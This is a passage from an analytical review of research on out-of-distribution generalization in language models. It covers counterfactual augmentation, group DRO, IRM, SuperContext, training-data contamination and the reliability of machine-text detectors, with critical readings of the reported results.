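| 50 reviews + 350 semi-factuals | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 reviews | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| 100 reviews + 700 corrections | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 reviews | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
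| 1,707 reviews + human counterfactuals | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 reviews + automatic counterfactuals | 79.4 | 80.6 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

RoBERTa trained on 100 corrected reviews scored nine points higher on tweets than RoBERTa trained on all 1,707 reviews. Most of that lead did not come from rationales, because training on 100 uncorrected reviews already beat training on the full set by more than seven points. Lu and colleagues think the full set made the model fit film reviews too closely. Compared with the same number of uncorrected reviews, the corrections added between 0.7 and 1.9 points, while scores on tweets had a standard deviation of about four points between runs.

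Marking rationales seems to help a little. When the program replaced words at random, including rationales, scores were 0.4 to 2.4 points lower than with the same number of semi-factuals. Lu and colleagues also calculate that their method is nearly 28 times as efficient as writing counterfactuals by hand. Most of that gain comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707, since marking a review took 184 seconds and rewriting one took 300.

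The table's results for counterfactuals are less encouraging. On RoBERTa, automatically generated counterfactuals clearly improved accuracy only on tweets, and they lowered it by 1.7 points on Yelp. Those made by humans barely changed accuracy on SST-2 and Amazon and lowered it on tweets and Yelp.

Yang and other colleagues applied a similar idea to named-entity recognition in FactMix (2022), which augments a few labelled examples by changing both the words around a name and the name itself.

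### Why counterfactual data can fail

Most of the gains above come from sentiment analysis. For natural language inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared counterfactual and ordinary training sets of the same size in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa-base on 8,300 examples from a counterfactual version of SNLI (1,700 original examples and their edits) and separately on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The model trained on the counterfactual set did no better on MNLI. It did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits were useful as extra data, but no more useful than new examples.

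One reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original's words, so the counterfactual set had only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Editing an example may also take a worker as long as writing a new one, and if so, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem. Suppose the premise is that a woman's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once under each label, as "Nolan" did, but it isn't a shortcut, because changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. A model trained on the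 pair may learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

Their simplified linear model makes this precise. It has a true signal in two parts, of which editors change only the first, and an equally strong shortcut. Let μ₁ be the average value of the edited features in positive examples, and scale the whole true signal so that its squared length is 1. Augmentation then gives a larger test error than no augmentation when

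‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

In this model, edits that cover less than about three-quarters of the true signal do more harm than good. The effect also appears in real text, though the exact threshold won't carry over. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 NLI examples in which all the edits inserted words. It scored 79.3 on other insertions but 55.0 on edits involving negation, where a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69.3.

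RoBERTa scored 70.0 on MNLI after training on the full mix of edits, compared with 73.8 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. BERT, the weaker model, scored 60.2 with the edits and 59.7 with ordinary data. The edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. They also strengthened a known shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction, because workers often created contradictions by adding "not". On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 with counterfactual data and 63.3 without it.

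These results are consistent with the gains in sentiment analysis. Yang's experiments used only 1,707 original reviews, and a few explicit words often express most of a review's sentiment, so swapping words probably covers much more of the true signal than it does in natural language inference. Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI when the training set stayed the same size, so varying the edits is a better goal than adding more of them.

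### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a model can do well overall while failing on a small group of examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the error on whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is its error on text x with label y, and E_g is the average over group g. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups by its three labels and by whether an example contains a negation word. Entailments with a negation word were the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction gets these examples wrong, but this raises its average error only slightly.

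At first, group DRO barely helped, because a large network can fit nearly every training example, leaving no group with a high training loss for the method to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

The method assumes that a developer knows which group each training example belongs to and that future data will be a mixture of the same groups. It can therefore protect against a known shortcut, such as negation, but is not guaranteed to protect against an unlabelled shortcut or a new domain.

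### Looking for stable features

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, also needs training data divided into environments, such as film reviews and thermostat reviews. It learns a representation φ, which turns text into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into labels:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w, φ), where w must be the best classifier on φ in every environment e

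R_e is the average error in environment e. Suppose φ includes the word "predictable", which is a complaint in a film review but praise in a thermostat review. No single w is best for both kinds of review, so IRM should drop the word and keep a phrase like "waste of money", which is negative in both.

If the two environments were film reviews and reviews of crime novels, "predictable" would be a complaint in both, and IRM could keep it as a sign of a negative review. The model would then fail on reviews of thermostats. IRM thus assumes that the training environments differ in the ways that matter, and that whatever is stable across them will stay stable in new data. The survey lists as an advantage that IRM needs no extra knowledge to manipulate the data, but someone still has to choose the environments.

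Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested such methods on seven image datasets, holding back one domain at a time for testing. When they chose each method's settings using only the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. Two forms of the adversarial training described above scored 66.4 and 66.1. The best of the nine methods scored 67.2, so none beat careful ordinary training by a meaningful margin.

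IRM did much better than ordinary training in one case, a dataset of digits whose colours act as an artificial shortcut. It scored 70.2 against 58.5, but only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. Otherwise, both scored about 52. This suggests that IRM can remove a shortcut that fits its assumptions, but that a developer may be unable to find the right settings without data from the new domain.

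These are image results, so they can't show how the methods rank on text. They don't contradict group DRO's success on MNLI, because Sagawa and colleagues tested on the groups they had trained on, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on domains the models had never seen.

### Preserving pre-trained features

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on film reviews can damage the features it learned from a wide range of text. The usual first step is to add a new output layer with random values. This layer makes large errors at first, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer at once to reduce them. The lower layers may adapt to film reviews in ways that make them less useful for other text.

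Kumar and colleagues proposed a two-step alternative in 2022. The developer first freezes the pre-trained layers and trains only the output layer, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tunes the whole model. Because the output layer already works when fine-tuning starts, the errors are smaller and the pre-trained layers need to change less. The proof of this benefit concerns a two-layer linear network, which is much simpler than the deep neural models for which the survey describes the benefit as proven. In the single comparison in GLUE-X, the two-step method was only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and other colleagues combined the two-step method with prompting in a 2023 paper on cross-domain question answering.

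### SuperContext

The methods so far change how a model trains. SuperContext, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*, leaves the large language model (LLM) as it is and gives it a smaller model's answer. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. For sentiment analysis, the method works as follows:

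1. A developer fine-tunes ELECTRA-large, with 334 million parameters, on SST-2 film-review sentences.
2. ELECTRA labels a review from another source and gives its confidence, for example "positive" and 0.93.
3. A program puts the review, the label and the confidence into a prompt, along with an instruction to use the small model's prediction as a reference.
4. The LLM gives the final label.

The idea is that ELECTRA knows the task and the LLM knows more about different domains. The researchers tested it on samples from 15 of the GLUE-X test sets:

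| Method | ChatGPT | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| LLM with 16 examples | 72.28 | 58.54 |
| ELECTRA-large alone | 79.86 | 76.84 |
| SuperContext | 80.05 | 79.08 |

ELECTRA has two scores because the two LLMs were tested on different samples. SuperContext scored far higher than either LLM alone, but with ChatGPT it scored only 0.19 points higher than ELECTRA alone.

ChatGPT mostly copied the labels of the small model, ELECTRA. When the researchers left ELECTRA's confidence out of the prompt, ChatGPT's scores matched ELECTRA's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks. With the confidence included, ChatGPT changed 3.02% of ELECTRA's labels (about 1,320 of 43,728). About 58% of those changes corrected an error.

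Yang and colleagues compare that figure with a 50% chance level. Changing labels at random would do much worse, because ELECTRA was usually right, so ChatGPT's choices were better than random. But ChatGPT had access to the confidence scores, and a simple program that reversed ELECTRA's least confident answers might come close to 50% on two-label tasks. Testing such a program would show how much ChatGPT's own knowledge contributed.

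Copying also lowered scores where ChatGPT was the better model. On duplicate questions from QQP, with ELECTRA trained on MRPC, ChatGPT alone scored 69.94 and ELECTRA 54.36. SuperContext scored 55.06, losing nearly all of ChatGPT's advantage. On grammatical acceptability, ChatGPT with 16 examples scored 47.15 and SuperContext 41.47.

The larger gain for Llama 2 is less certain. It required adding 16 examples to the prompt, and without them SuperContext scored 73.89, below ELECTRA alone. The whole gain comes from the two test sets for MRPC, mainly QQP, where the score rose from 27.66 to 57.22. Across the other 13 test sets, SuperContext was very slightly worse than ELECTRA. According to the paper, Llama 2 changed only 2.05% of ELECTRA's answers for MRPC. Those changes could raise accuracy by at most about two points, but the reported score for the task rose by 17.

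Yang and colleagues also tested whether SuperContext reduces made-up answers, using SQuAD 2.0, in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage. The test was in-distribution and used RoBERTa-large as the small model. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 32.35 to 54.65 on unanswerable questions but fell from 79.35 to 60.71 on answerable ones, so overall accuracy rose only from 55.82 to 57.68. SuperContext mainly made ChatGPT more willing to decline, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. The comparison doesn't include RoBERTa-large on its own, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT improved on the small model's answers in this test.

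## Large language models, unknown training data and trust

Researchers could call GLUE-X's test sets out-of-distribution for ELECTRA because they had chosen the model's fine-tuning data. The SuperContext experiments used the same tests on ChatGPT, but only OpenAI knows which texts ChatGPT was trained on. If those texts included many Yelp reviews, the Yelp test was out-of-distribution for ELECTRA but not for ChatGPT. In the survey, Yang and colleagues call for a new definition of "out-of-distribution" for large language models but don't propose one.

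### What secret training data hide

The survey's condition P_train ≠ P_test sets no minimum difference, so it almost always holds for these models. A developer needs to know whether the training data covered texts like these reviews well, which nobody can check without access to the data.

Contamination, the presence of test examples in the training data, is a separate unknown. A model may have learned from thousands of Flipkart reviews without seeing any from the test set. The test reviews would then be new examples from a familiar distribution, and a high score would be little evidence of OOD generalization. If the model had also seen the test reviews with their labels, a high score might not even show that it could classify new Flipkart reviews.

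It is also unclear which data P_train should describe. A large language model learns from general text, then from examples of instructions and good answers, and a user may add more examples in the prompt. A request to summarize a contract could resemble plenty of the general text but nothing in the instruction data.

P_test can be just as unclear. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that the range of prompts for a given use is usually not well defined. They weighted the questions in four benchmarks differently, as if different users were asking them. Scores shifted by as much as 10%, and models shifted by as many as five places in rankings of at most 14 models. Even if developers published all their training data, a tester would still have to decide which users' questions the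 test should represent.

### The survey's substitutes

Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of test data that researchers use instead.

*Synthetic data* are texts that an algorithm generates or that people write to be difficult. They are unlikely to be exact copies of training texts but may still resemble them. For example, a review written by one language model could be very predictable to another. A model may also score low because the texts were made to be difficult, as with the adversarial sets in BOSS.

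*Newer data* are texts written after a model's training data end, which for the ChatGPT of early 2023 meant after 2021. This is the best of the three protections against contamination, but a dataset released in 2022 may still contain reviews written in 2019. Newer reviews may also closely resemble older ones, and once a test set is public, developers can train the next model on it.

*Unseen classes* are labels missing from the training data. A classifier trained only on the labels "positive" and "negative" cannot output "sarcastic", but a large language model can if the prompt offers that option. However, the label is new only to the classifier, since the large model's training data probably included a lot of text about sarcasm. The test therefore mostly measures whether the large model can follow a new instruction. Yang and colleagues think that large language models reduce this problem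 but don't solve it.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Yang was a co-author of an early attempt to use newer data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, chose two datasets released in 2022: product reviews from Flipkart and medical cases from DDXPlus. They sampled 331 reviews and 100 cases, with 50 possible diagnoses. The samples were small because OpenAI did not yet offer a way to query ChatGPT automatically. None of the models received examples or further training for the test. These are some of the F1 scores:

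| Model | Parameters, as listed in the study | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 billion | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| Random guessing | | 20.0 | 4.0 |

DeBERTa-L, which its developers had fine-tuned for natural language inference, tied with ChatGPT on Flipkart reviews but barely beat random guessing on DDXPlus diagnoses. The smaller differences between scores mean little, because chance could move a Flipkart score by about five points either way and a DDXPlus score by about eight. These estimates assume that F1 behaves roughly like a percentage of correct answers.

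The study also has no in-distribution scores, so it can't show that the change in data lowered ChatGPT's accuracy. ChatGPT's score of 20.2 might reflect the difficulty of choosing among 50 diagnoses. It might also reflect the form of the answers, since Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to offer informal medical suggestions instead of a definite diagnosis.

They acknowledged the weakness of their test data. They proposed calling the datasets "out-of-example", meaning that the items were absent from ChatGPT's training data, and argued that the distribution might also have changed over time, though they did not measure this.

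In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, April Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) used the datasets to test Llama 2 and Mixtral, and stated that they also assumed both datasets were out-of-distribution. This was a bigger assumption for these models, which were released after the datasets became public and so could have been trained on them.

### Whether GLUE-X can test ChatGPT

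Wang and colleagues also wrote that GLUE-X cannot measure ChatGPT's OOD robustness, because ChatGPT's training data may include all of GLUE. Later that year, Yang and colleagues wrote in the survey that no model tested on GLUE-X, "including InstructGPT and ChatGPT", had surpassed human performance on its OOD tests. Four of the survey's ten authors, including Yang, also wrote the ChatGPT study. In the SuperContext paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, where a model works from instructions and examples in its prompt, remained far behind humans on OOD language understanding.

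Some of GLUE-X's OOD test data, such as QQP and MRPC, come from GLUE itself, which strengthens the objection. A model trained on all of GLUE would have seen data from both datasets.

There is a reasonable case for testing ChatGPT on data it may have seen, because contamination normally raises scores. If ChatGPT still does worse than people, its true ability is probably no better than its score suggests. A contaminated benchmark can therefore provide evidence that a model fails at a task, but not that it succeeds.

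This defence supports only the narrow claim that ChatGPT, with the prompts the researchers used, did not beat people on these datasets. It doesn't show that distribution shift was the reason. It doesn't make any estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy loss reliable either, because contamination could raise the in-distribution score, the OOD score or both. Better prompts might also have helped, as the 16 added examples did in the SuperContext experiments. The survey's sentence is therefore a defensible comparison with humans but weak evidence about generalization.

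### Measuring shift between groups of users

More recent work avoids part of the problem by comparing two models that share the same unknown training data. For each comparison of chatbot models, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same pre-trained model, so pre-training can't explain a difference between them.

They also measured the shift, mainly with MAUVE, which compares numerical representations of two sets of texts and is close to 1 when the sets are alike. Random samples of the requests scored 0.96.

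| What changed | MAUVE | Comparisons lost by the model without matching data | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The overall loss rate was 73%, but these rows differ greatly. When only time had passed, the two copies were nearly even, although the loss grew with the gap in months. The design partly explains why they were so close, because the copy with newer data had also learned from the earlier months and so had much in common with the other.

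The measured shift did not predict the loss well across the three kinds of change. Requests from different user groups were the most alike, but the loss between groups was as large as the loss between places. This may be because some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests out of the training data, but a model trained on the same group could still have learned from near-copies. The differences between places may also partly reflect language, since one of the examples from Paris is in French even though the researchers restricted the data to English.

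The method can't show, however, whether a request was unfamiliar to the original pre-trained model.

### Out-of-distribution tests of agents

Yang's later work on agents, which are language models that plan and use tools, includes at least one OOD test. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Yang co-authored, describes an agent that stores its past attempts at tasks and looks up similar ones when it plans. Like SuperContext, this method leaves the large language model unchanged.

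The researchers filled the agent's memory with attempts at questions from four datasets, then tested the agent on three others: MusiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA. For each new question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts. The memory improved scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The test data were not in the memory, but they may have been in the training data of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the models that planned and carried out the work.

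Zhou and colleagues report contamination across all seven datasets. Their evidence is that o4-mini's F1 was 48.8 when it answered from its own knowledge but 30.8 when it used web search. This is suggestive at best. When another model judged more leniently whether the answers matched in meaning, the score fell only from 62.8 to 60.7, and it rose on MusiQue. Much of the fall in F1 may come from differently worded answers, and irrelevant search results could also have misled the model.

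The agent used the same models with and without memory, so contamination wouldn't necessarily explain the gain from adding memory. But the result shows a gain on new question sets and doesn't measure how much accuracy the agent lost when the questions changed.

### From generalization to trust

The survey connects OOD generalization to trust mainly through the use of models in fields such as medicine and finance. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

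1. A model in a hospital or bank will meet texts that differ from its training data.
2. Models often lose accuracy on such texts.
3. Mistakes in these settings can do serious harm.
4. A high in-distribution score is therefore not enough reason to trust a model there.

This is a good argument for testing models on data from the settings where people will use them. Its second step is the weakest, at least for the fields in question, because none of GLUE-X's test sets comes from medicine or finance and the DDXPlus experiment had no in-distribution comparison. Yang and colleagues also focus this part of the survey on medium-sized models and say that ChatGPT can generalize.

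The conclusion is also only about what is insufficient. A model that kept all its accuracy on new data could still be untrustworthy, which matters because the survey goes on to link OOD generalization with social bias. It also cites surveys of factuality and hallucination (made-up statements) in its discussion of robustness, and proposes alignment methods as a future direction. Each of these problems can come from distribution shift, but each can also occur without it:

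| Problem | With a shift | Without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | A hospital uses abbreviations that were missing from the training records | Two diseases have the same symptoms in the records |
| Social bias | A model trained mostly on US texts does worse on Chilean ones | Training and test texts both link nurses with "she" |
| False statement | An official leaves office after training ends | The training texts repeat a common mistake |
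| Harmful answer | A request is unlike any in the safety training | The safety training rewarded the wrong answer |

Social bias is the clearest case. The survey's examples include systems that link a pronoun to an occupation according to gender stereotypes. If the test texts contain the same stereotypes as the training texts, such a system can score well because of its bias, and correcting the bias might lower its score. As with any shortcut, an OOD test would expose the problem only if the new texts didn't follow the stereotypes. The survey says that poor OOD generalization is "related to" social bias, which is true, but it doesn't mention that a biased system can also do well on new texts that share its bias.

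Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, separate these problems more carefully. They list OOD generalization, reliable output and fairness as different dimensions of robustness, and trace unfairness to flaws in the training data. They also describe how the dimensions interact. An unfamiliar question may fall outside a model's knowledge and make hallucination more likely, while training for fairness might reduce OOD generalization. However, they define robustness to include accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness. This connects robustness to trust by definition, and experiments on distribution shift can support claims about only one part of robustness.

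Resistance to deliberate attacks is another separate property. April Yang and colleagues tested one method designed for attacks and another designed for OOD data on both kinds of robustness, and found that improvements in one kind transferred only partly to the other. The relation between the two was neutral for the smaller Llama 2 model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. Three models and two datasets assumed to be OOD are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results are a reason not to treat one kind of robustness as evidence of the other.

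The survey's argument for alignment methods is its least developed. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, including training on human preferences, could improve OOD robustness, but they offer no mechanism or result. Such training also relies on a limited set of examples, so its effects may not carry over to new situations. Yang has since co-authored work on making language models less toxic by knowledge editing, which changes selected parameters. Models can also give toxic answers to familiar prompts, however, so reducing toxicity does not necessarily improve OOD robustness.

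### A test case: detecting machine-written text

Programs that detect machine-written text are useful for examining the link with trust because their developers know the training data and a mistake can lead to a false accusation against a student. Yang co-authored *MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines human texts from ten datasets with texts from 27 language models. According to its published abstract, the best detector identified 84.12% of out-of-domain texts from a new language model.

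That figure covers only machine-written texts. The full results in the preprint, *MAGE* (2023), also show how often the detector recognized human writing:

| Test data | Human texts recognized | Machine texts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and models | 82.80% | 98.27% |
| New domains | 38.05% | 98.75% |
| New domains and a new model, GPT-4 | 52.50% | 99.14% |
| The same, with an adjusted threshold | 88.78% | 84.12% |

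Before the adjustment, the detector caught nearly all of GPT-4's texts but also labelled almost half of the human texts as machine-written. It still usually gave machine texts higher scores than human ones, but the cut-off between the two labels was in the wrong place. The researchers moved the cut-off using a few labelled examples from domains that the detectors had not trained on. For one Reddit forum, they used only four examples.

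The preprint's abstract reports 86.54%, while the published abstract reports 84.12%. The 86.54% figure is the printed average for human and machine texts, but the average of 88.78 and 84.12 is 86.45.

Even the adjusted detector would be risky in a school. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written. At these rates, it would flag about 84 of the machine-written essays and 101 of the 900 human ones, so most of the accused students would be innocent.

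The cause was similar to the shortcuts in the survey. The detector relied heavily on how predictable a text was, because machine-written texts tend to be more predictable than human ones. Simple stories and short news summaries by people can also be predictable, and they were among the texts it most often misclassified. The same reliance made the detector vulnerable to paraphrasing. With the adjusted threshold, it recognized only 37.05% of paraphrased machine texts.

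In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (July 2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on nine of the ten MAGE domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The model gave 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-generated. A rule that treats low confidence as a warning, like the one in Yang's survey, would miss these errors.

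Shen and colleagues compared detectors by the share of machine-generated texts each one caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. This share fell from 80.1% in-distribution to an average of 58.8% on new domains, ranging from 27.4% on XSum news summaries to 86.6% on Reddit. A method that used ten labelled human texts and ten machine-generated texts from the new domain raised the average to 69.0%. This is domain adaptation, which requires knowing the new domain in advance.

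Detection may be even harder in real use, because setting the threshold for a 1% error rate requires human-written texts from the new domain, which a school may not have. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), a detection study, also describes MAGE as especially challenging when the threshold is fixed.

But a change of source doesn't always make detection worse. Shen and colleagues tested a MAGE-trained detector on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers. At the same 1% error rate, it caught 89.6% of the machine texts, more than on MAGE itself, but it caught 3.8% on FAID, a benchmark of academic writing.
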